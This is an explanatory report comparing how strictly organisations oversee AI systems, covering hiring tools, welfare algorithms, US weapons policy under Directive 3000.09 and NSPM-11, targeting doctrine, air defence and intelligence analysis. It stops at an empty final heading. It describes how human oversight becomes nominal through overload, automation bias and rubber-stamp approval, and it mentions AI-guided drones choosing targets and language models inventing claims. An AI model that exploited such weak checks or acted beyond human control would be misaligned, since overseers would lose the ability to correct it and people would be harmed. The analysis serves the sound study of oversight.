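# How much human oversight organisations impose on AI systems, across sectors

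## What is human oversight of AI, and how can its strictness be compared?

Human oversight of AI means having people check, supervise, correct or stop an AI system in use. For example, a radiologist may re-examine a scan that the software has marked as clear, or an engineer may watch error rates on a dashboard and switch a model off when they rise. Organisations do this because AI systems make mistakes, can treat some groups of people worse than others and sometimes fail in conditions that their designers did not foresee. In some fields the law also requires it, notably under the European Union's AI Act. The amount of oversight varies widely between organisations. One may require a named person to approve every output, while another may review a handful a week, or none until somebody complains.

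Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. A colleague who happens to notice an error is not providing oversight, because somebody has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervening, and either can fail on its own. People who monitor need the right information, and must notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. People who intervene need permission, skill and the will to act, and there must still be time to act. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms become rarer or milder, so an organisation can employ many overseers and still have little effective oversight.

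### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role in oversight. With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone watching at the time.

These ideas come from older scales of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank produced one in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea machines. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that rates each stage of a task separately, with higher levels giving the machine more authority. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

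Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that requiring a person's approval differs in kind, not just in degree, from giving them a veto, because it reverses what happens when the person does nothing. They call the approval a gate and the veto a switch. A simple test follows from this, which is to ask what would happen if the person fell asleep. The person is in the loop if the work would stop, and on the loop at best if it would continue.

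A single machine can be under different levels of human oversight for different decisions. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, is on the loop for routes, and has no live role in emergency braking, although someone may have adjusted its sensitivity beforehand. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole organisation "human in the loop" without naming the decision. The human's role can also shift with AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In a 2026 podcast of the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux observed that agents act on their own recommendations, which tends to move people from in the loop to on it,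 and that they work too fast for anyone to monitor them meaningfully without technical help.

A more serious difficulty is that a person can occupy either position and have no real chance to object. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives several examples. Between 2014 and 2019 Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but many let them through unexamined because management rewarded volume. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had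 the power to intervene, but she was watching television on her phone, and Uber had not built in adequate means to detect or prevent such distraction.

Even reviewers with the time to check an AI system's output and the power to overrule it can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Experiments have found this bias in radiologists at every level of experience.

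Baum and Laux conclude that someone who clicks "approve" without judging is in the loop but provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. They would reserve the word "oversight" for the supervising role. A comparison across sectors needs a broader definition that includes approval, because many organisations treat approval as their main safeguard. But as Baum and Laux warn, having a person in the loop is not automatically stricter than having one on the loop.

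### Where a person can step in

Following one output from creation to effect makes the options concrete. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hiring system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. One module transcribes the applicant's answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates them. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. Suppose an able applicant with a bad microphone scores 41.

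The employer could first have acted to prevent this before the system went live. It could have tested the system on noisy recordings and a range of accents, and used the results to set a rule that no score counts once transcription errors pass some limit. This is mostly preparation for oversight, since the system is not yet in use, but Baum and Laux treat limits that people set in advance and revise with experience as one way of being on the loop.

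Once the score exists, a hiring manager can look at it before anyone writes to the applicant, and can disregard it. This is prior approval, a check made before an output is used or an action is taken. The check may be less thorough than it sounds. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, points out in *Meaningful human involvement* that, within one hiring process, a manager can weigh up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but reject another candidate with a click because of a low score. The applicant who scored 41 risks being rejected this way.

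Live monitoring takes place while the system is running. In Gaube and colleagues' example, a tool warns the manager of bad audio and high error rates, and a technician watches whether ratings drift apart between groups of applicants. Sampling means checking only a chosen share of outputs, for example by listening to one recording in twenty. An audit takes place after decisions have taken effect. It may show that applicants with poor audio did badly all year, which helps later applicants and perhaps allows the employer to reopen this applicant's case.

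Gaube and colleagues sort these activities into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In the hiring case, the manager can correct a decision about one applicant but will hardly notice patterns across many, which are visible to the technician, who may never see the individual applicant. Adding overseers does not always improve safety. In their detailed version of the hiring case, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two people who both held the role.

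### Four measures of strictness

Strictness is how much people check, how thoroughly, how early, and with what power to overrule the system. Each part needs its own measure.

The share of outputs checked is the easiest measure of strictness to count, but it can mislead on its own because it also matters which outputs reach the reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point based on an exploratory experiment with one task and one model, in which different set-ups of the system routed cases to reviewers differently. The experiment did not test how well the reviewers performed. A random 5% sample gives a fair picture of all the outputs, while a 5% sample made up of the cases where the system was least certain may catch more errors but will miss those the system made with confidence.

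Depth covers the time spent on each item and the reviewer's expertise and independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that builds and tests software, sets a demanding standard for expertise: reviewers should be able to do the task unaided and should practise doing so. Independence is harder to secure. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. Through long use, the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's, so their second opinion is honest but only partly independent. An organisation can protect independence by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, or by having two people assess a case without knowing each other's answer.

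Timing means whether the check comes before or after the output takes effect, regardless of how long the delay is. Baum and Laux note that if an office holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them after review, the check still comes before they take effect. A review ten minutes after a payment has left the account comes too late to stop the payment.

A person overrides an AI system by rejecting or reversing what it proposed or did. The authority to override ranges from rejecting or changing a single output to halting the whole system, but it is of little use if exercising it harms the person who does so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore requires that overriding not harm a person's career where the employer measures throughput. The Polish advisers had formal authority to override, but their case would not have met this requirement.

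Draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, counts human involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer sees the decision while it can still change, is able to alter it, understands the system and considers the relevant data, according to the law firm Burges Salmon in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*.

Oversight can be stricter on one measure and less strict on another. In a hypothetical example, two offices each handle 400 cases a day with the same AI system, and each pays for eight hours of human checking a day. In one, a clerk approves every case. In the other, an expert examines a random 5%, or 20 cases. Without breaks, the clerk has 72 seconds per case and the expert has 24 minutes.

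| Measure | Clerk approves all 400 | Expert samples 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share checked | 100% | 5% |
| Depth | 72 seconds; general training; sees the AI's answer first | 24 minutes; specialist; judges the file before seeing the AI's answer |
| Timing | Before effect | After effect |
| Authority | Can reject a single case | Can reopen cases and suspend the system |

The clerk's office is stricter on share and timing, and the expert's is stricter on depth and authority. Which one protects people better depends on the errors. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, or eight a day, even an expert who never misses an error will see only 0.4 of them on an average day. The clerk therefore catches more individual errors if he spots more than one in twenty. He also catches them before they hurt anyone, which is what counts for a person who would otherwise be wrongly refused a payment that day.

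The expert does better with faults that repeat. The daily sample has a 34% chance of containing at least one error, and over ten working days the chance rises to 98%. With 24 minutes for a file, the expert also has time to find out why the system went wrong and have the cause removed, which the clerk can hardly do in 72 seconds.

The clerk's advantage depends on whether he still reads the cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, reports repeated warnings in the literature that reviewers start approving material without properly checking it when they are overloaded or when the text is very fluent. If the clerk has reached that point, his 100% share has no value, and the office would do better to sample fewer cases and review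 them properly.

There is no natural way to weigh the four measures against each other, so a single strictness score would hide important differences. One organisation is clearly stricter than another only if it is at least as strict on all four measures and stricter on at least one. Otherwise, it is more useful to describe how they differ, for example by saying that one checks more, but later. An organisation's strictness can also change over time. Under staged loosening, it starts by requiring prior approval and reduces the checks as the system establishes a record.

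### Written rules and actual practice

Each of the four measures applies both to what an organisation's rules require and to what its staff do. The two can differ greatly. Inside Privacy reports in *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* that the ICO found many employers described their recruitment tools as only supporting human decisions, when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement.

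Records of reviewers' work show how oversight is practised better than policies do. The most obvious measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, but it means little without knowing how often the system is wrong. In the clerk's office, a 2% error rate implies about 160 errors in a month of 20 working days. If the log for that month shows two overrides, the clerk is not reviewing, whatever the policy requires. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably questions, on this basis, how independent the officers' judgement was, but careful officers could produce the same figure if the system were right 95% of the time. A high override rate is also ambiguous, since it may result from attentive reviewers or from a system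 that should never have gone into service.

Other records help distinguish these explanations. The minutes spent per item show whether reviewers had enough time for a real check. Written reasons for rejection show whether they found faults or merely disagreed with the system's style. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch gives the most direct evidence. X-ray screening software does this by inserting images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and telling operators at once whether they missed one.

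The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes most of these records. It lists override frequency, error detection rates, reaction times, a maximum workload per shift and a fixed sampling rate for decision logs, such as 10%. Gathering such evidence takes time and money. Laux gave the example of an employer who hands an overseer two sheets of instructions and ticks the box for training. He said the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions worked, but conceded that checklists are faster, cheaper and easier to scale.

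## How much control do people keep over AI in weapons and targeting?

Armed forces use AI to search surveillance images, suggest targets, guide drones and shoot down incoming missiles. American policy does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets or require a person to control every weapon by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. News reports often give the impression that it does one or the other.

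### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, and autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop, or on the loop if an operator can watch and halt the attack.

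Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely the operator chooses the target. If the operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks, a missile that then homes in on those tanks is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. A weapon ordered to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because it selects which tanks to attack.

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Such a rule would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons, whereas the directive sets out how developers can get permission for them. Its central requirement concerns what a weapon's design must make possible, and the word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It quotes a 2018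 US government paper that described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The revised directive does not contain it either.

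Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy enemy tanks in a certain valley during the next two hours. She has judged that the attack is lawful, that no civilians are near and that the drone suits the task. The directive requires the drone to stay within limits of time and area that match her intentions, and to break off or request more input if it cannot. Her judgment shapes the mission as a whole, but she is not in the loop for individual attacks. If the drone finds four tanks, it can attack each one without further approval, even if she stops monitoring it after the launch.

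Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the 2012 phrase about "appropriate levels" without resolving its ambiguity. The flexibility has a practical reason, since a crew under missile attack could lose its ship if it deliberated for as long as makes sense before a planned air strike. But it also makes the rule hard to break, because outsiders have no fixed level against which to judge whether a weapon leaves too little to human judgment. The British wording is just as open. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, gives it as "appropriate human oversight".

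The directive is firmer about what must happen before a weapon reaches the troops. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that monitoring is in place to detect changes in its surroundings, data or use. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

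Exempt weapons must be tested too. Testing must use realistic conditions and an adversary who adapts, and it must continue when the software changes. Operators need controls they can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the directive expressly states that this does not mean commanders should avoid all risk by never engaging.

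By the measures introduced earlier, the senior review is very strict in its timing and authority, because officials can stop a weapon before it exists. But they review only the weapon's design, not individual strikes. On paper, the Pentagon is stricter about software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a rule that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

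Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply the review. DefenseScoop (2023), a news site on military technology, found that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. But Congress must by law receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and notice of every waiver.

### The rules under revision

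On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No update was publicly known by early December 2026, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon could have updated the directive without telling the public, although it must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change.

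The memorandum gives little guidance on how much human judgment the new version should require. Commanders must remain accountable, and AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Having a person on the loop would meet that definition. The memorandum would therefore allow the Pentagon to loosen the directive, but does not require it to.

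Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste in a June letter and asked how the new directive would keep autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets from causing attacks on American troops. He also feared that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to provoke such incidents, because the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an accident.

In April 2026 the Pentagon had already approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change, and the document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in a report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, in which "a human initiates actions", with later ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that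 the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the chapter, because the official described current practice and the chapter concerns the future. The official's assurance goes further than Directive 3000.09, which would permit autonomous weapons after review, so the Pentagon could change its practice without breaking its own directive. The assurance also covers only "critical" decisions, a word the official did not define.

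The doctrine also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions that AI has helped to make, but does not provide them. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robotic weapons to begin operating by October 2027.

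Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act, finished on 10 June. They would keep the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment but add specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and switch to manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

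Apart from the nuclear clause, these provisions call for a person to supervise the system ("on the loop") rather than approve its actions in advance. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The records may matter more than the supervision, because investigators could use them to work out why a system picked a target. The office that would have to check the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

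The provisions were not law by early December 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted on 17 November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common version, and had little time before Democrats took control of both. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, published in early December, described doubts about support for the new command, so it was still unclear whether the oversight rules would become law.

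### Human decisions in an AI-assisted strike

A planned strike involves many decisions before anyone fires. In the hypothetical case below, an air force considers bombing a building that may hold missiles. The division of labour between people and software follows Directive 3000.09, which allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track, identify and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects them. It also follows the April doctrine, which holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing.

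| Step | What AI may do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Little | What the attacks should achieve and which kinds of target matter |
| Find | Search images and signals, and flag the building | Whether the flag deserves further work |
| Confirm | Compare data from several sources | Whether the building really holds missiles, and who else is in or near it |
| Rank | Put possible targets in order | Which to attack first, and which to leave alone |
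| Approve | Propose a weapon and a time, and estimate the damage | Whether the strike is lawful and worth the expected harm |
| Strike | Guide the weapon to the building | Whether to launch and, where the weapon allows it, whether to abort |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | What the strike hit, and whether to attack again |

A commander approves the strike, but she relies on what others accepted earlier. If an analyst wrongly confirms that a clinic is a missile store, the lawyers reviewing the strike will weigh the expected harm against the value of destroying missiles that are not there. Nobody after the analyst might look at the original images again. The analyst's confirmation therefore deserves at least as much attention as the commander's approval, although public statements about human control are usually about the approval.

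The April doctrine describes a role for AI in confirmation, because it can quickly compare data from several platforms. This helps if the sources are independent. If the same software flags a building and then corroborates the flag, or if every source draws on one outdated record, their agreement is weak evidence. People also trust agreement between sources too much when no AI is involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location. He authorised fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped him, but he wants a person to keep making the decision.

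Speed puts further pressure on reviewers. If AI proposes ten times as many targets and the staff does not grow, officers have a tenth of the time to review each one and may end up approving targets unread. The doctrine predicts that AI will raise the tempo of operations and shorten the time from detection to attack. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports.

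Directive 3000.09 is of limited help here because it applies only to weapon systems. If software proposes a building to an analyst and a pilot then strikes it with an ordinary guided bomb, the software could fall outside the directive even though it did much of the target selection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software-run kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. But much ordinary software feeds into targeting, and a definition that covered all of it would overwhelm reviewers. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets.

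The classification also depends on intent. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if its makers don't intend it to act autonomously in any mode. Two weapons with similar abilities could therefore face different reviews, depending on how the Pentagon means to use them. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

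### Air defence, where seconds count

A crew defending against an incoming missile may not have time for even one of the planned strike's seven steps. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. If twenty arrive together, an operator who had to approve each interception would have two and a half seconds for each. Some air defence systems, such as the American Patriot, therefore have an automatic mode, in which the system engages incoming threats by itself while the crew supervises.

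Directive 3000.09 exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend bases with people in them, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the weapon may select only objects as targets, not people. It must still pass the ordinary approvals for new weapons. The crew makes most of the decisions beforehand, when it chooses the automatic mode and sets which objects count as threats, and can at most veto an engagement once the missiles are in the air.

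There are good reasons to treat these weapons differently. Requiring approval for each shot could get people under attack killed, whereas delaying a planned strike by an hour may do no harm. The surroundings also matter. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse the sensors. But he points out that in a city street, a child crouching by the roadside might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

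The case for the exemption is weaker where the directive extends it to weapons that protect drones and other unmanned vehicles. These weapons may fire by themselves to save a machine, so the argument about protecting human lives applies only indirectly. People can still be killed under a rule limited to objects, because aircraft have crews. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American plane over Iraq. Pressure for speed also affects purchasing. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 2026 memo that aims to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

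### What is known about practice

Evidence of how people supervise military AI in real operations is thin, and most of it comes from journalists. For example, a Bloomberg report on NDTV states that the AI company Anthropic provides tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for use in the 2026 American campaign against Iran. The report does not describe which decisions the tools supported or how staff checked their output.

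During the campaign a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The forces used AI in the campaign, but Bloomberg reported nothing that links it to this strike or rules out a link, so this evidence does not show that the strike was an AI error. Determining whether it was would require knowing how the site came onto a target list, what data confirmed it, and whether a reviewer had the time and information to notice the school.

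AI could also have prevented such a strike. Several targeting experts hope more AI will help, for example by automatically checking against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. That would add a check before the approval without replacing an existing one. The April doctrine has new material on protecting civilians, but it is unclear whether this reflects the war. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revision to a multi-year process.

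A strike in Ukraine more directly indicates that a machine chose what to hit. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that AI had then selected a specific target, probably propane tanks. The finding rests on accounts from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage and found an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise targets by sight. Much of this testimony comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage cannot show exactly what the operators ordered.

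Even if the account is right in every detail, the strike is hard to classify. If the operators chose the station as the target and the software only found a point to aim at, the drone resembles a guided missile and counts as semi-autonomous under the American definitions. If they only sent it to an area to find its own target, it was autonomous, though the danger to the people at the station was the same.

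The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which date from 2021. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

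Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are guidance, not binding rules, so the four officials were not admitting to a violation. The answers on monitoring are still troubling, because a person on the loop has to be watching, and arranging that once the system is in use would be late. Few staff were available to help, as the division that teaches the tenets had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

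### Can a supplier set limits?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may also impose limits on military AI, which soldiers, officials and legislators have overseen so far. A new Pentagon policy requires vendors to let the military deploy their models for "any lawful use". Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response, in February and March, as unprecedented coercive action against a prominent American technology firm.

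Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. A developer can claim some authority on reliability, since it has tested the model and knows many of its weaknesses. A contract that rules out a use is also a firmer safeguard than a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment", because breaches are easier to identify.

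The government's position is that the law should set the limits on military AI and that commanders, rather than companies, should apply them. In NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government's case is that troops could be in danger if a supplier withdrew a system during an operation, and that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for the use of force in a way that a company does not.

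The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets and that a person is always in the loop. If so, Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons would have restricted little of what the Pentagon was doing at the time. It would mainly have restricted the future uses that the April doctrine describes. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because the technology was not "yet" ready, so its objection may weaken as models improve. The lasting disagreement is over who decides when the technology is ready.

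In June, NSPM-11 strengthened the government's position with suppliers by ordering agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, because it requires a repeated pattern and does not mention every contractual restriction. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year where they need a supplier for national security, so an agency that depended on a restricted model could keep it temporarily. They must report each exception to the White House within 30 days.

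### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International law might settle some of the disputes between the Pentagon and its suppliers, but states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement that restricts particular types of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision. In September 2026 they agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as a starting point for the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November.

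According to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The group will recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and may propose a binding protocol. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

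The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict all others. Directive 3000.09 also distinguishes between people and objects, but it allows autonomous weapons to select people as targets if senior officials in Washington approve. Missile defences would probably be allowed under either approach, because they target objects and behave fairly predictably.

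In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating an instrument, but the Congressional Research Service counted only about 30 countries that had called for a complete ban. The United States did not support a ban as of March 2026. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, a ban would harm the people it is meant to protect. The experts in Geneva will have to address both this claim and the Red Cross's demands, and any state that rejects their text can withhold its consent.

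## How do intelligence agencies check what AI produces?

Intelligence agencies rarely get as clear a check on their work as an air force, which can usually photograph what it hit. Much of what they produce is judgement about uncertain events. If analysts write that a coup is likely and none happens, they may still have judged the odds correctly. Foreign governments also plant false documents and messages to mislead them. Readers, such as presidents and generals, often cannot examine the evidence because the agency protects its sources, so outsiders are unlikely to catch an error that the agency's own reviewers miss.

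Fluent AI text also makes checking harder. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Her article appeared in the CIA's journal but gives her personal view, and she did not test analysts at work.

### What the analytic standards require

American intelligence agencies must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The directive does not mention AI, so an assessment written by AI has to meet the same standards as any other. Analysis must be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine rules of "tradecraft", the working methods of good analysis.

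Suppose an AI system summarises reports from a foreign capital in one sentence: "We have high confidence that the general is likely to seize power this month." A reviewer would have to send this back, because the directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule is meant to avoid confusion. In the directive, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, while confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst could put the chance of a coup at 70% on the basis of strong evidence or of one rumour. Software can easily correct the wording, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the evidence supports 70% rather than 40%.

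The summary must also identify its sources and describe their quality, including their access to the information, their possible motives and the risk of deception. A list of reports is not enough, since five reports may all come from one informant. The reviewer needs to check the summary against the originals, because language models sometimes invent claims or attribute them to the wrong document.

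Analysts must separate information from assumptions and judgements, a distinction that a smooth summary can blur. A report that a general met two brigade commanders may be information, but the claim that they discussed a coup is a judgement. Analysts must also assess plausible alternatives, such as that the general was planning an exercise or that a rival was spreading rumours to get him arrested. Pfaff fears that AI will draw analysts towards the most common interpretation, and recommends using several models together with human judgement. She also suggests having people argue the opposing case, which may be the better safeguard because models trained on similar material could still make the same mistake.

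The directive is less strict about review before release. It makes the head of each agency responsible for applying the standards but does not require a second analyst or a named official to approve each product. Much of the review it requires happens after release. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the office evaluates hundreds of finished products, surveys thousands of analysts and managers every year, and interviews senior readers. Analysts can also take complaints about bias or poor tradecraft to an ombuds, an official who handles them confidentially.

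Such audits can come long after a report is issued. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised because they failed the standards. A presidential advisory board had found them among hundreds of reports from the previous decade, so some readers may have relied on faulty analysis for years. The CIA did not attribute the failures to AI.

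### From raw material to finished assessment

In the coup example, suppose that 2,000 messages, news items and agents' reports arrive overnight. An AI system translates them, sorts them and flags 60 for the analyst, who has no time to read the other 1,940. If the system wrongly rejected ten important items, she will not notice unless somebody checks the rejects. A random sample of 100 rejects has a 41% chance of containing at least one of the ten. Repeating the check daily for five days, with the same number of mistakes each day, raises the chance to 93%.

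One of the 60 is a message in which the general says it is "time to move". The analyst asks a linguist to check the original, because the general might be talking about a new house. The analyst also has to consider whether he knew someone was listening and wanted the agency to hear it. A system given only the text has little evidence for judging this, but a colleague who knows how the agency obtained the message may be able to tell.

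The AI system then drafts the main conclusions. The analyst, who has noted her own view beforehand, checks the draft against the sources. Colleagues who know the country's army also challenge the draft. A manager then decides whether to release it.

A person should sign an assessment when it is released, because readers may act on it from then on. Directive 203 does not require this signature, although an agency's own rules may. A manager approving an assessment, like a commander approving a strike, relies on what others accepted earlier, so the analyst's decisions to trust the sorting and the translation need their own record. Pfaff proposes that analysts mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts they used, and that agencies keep logs so they can trace errors later.

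### Light checks and heavy checks

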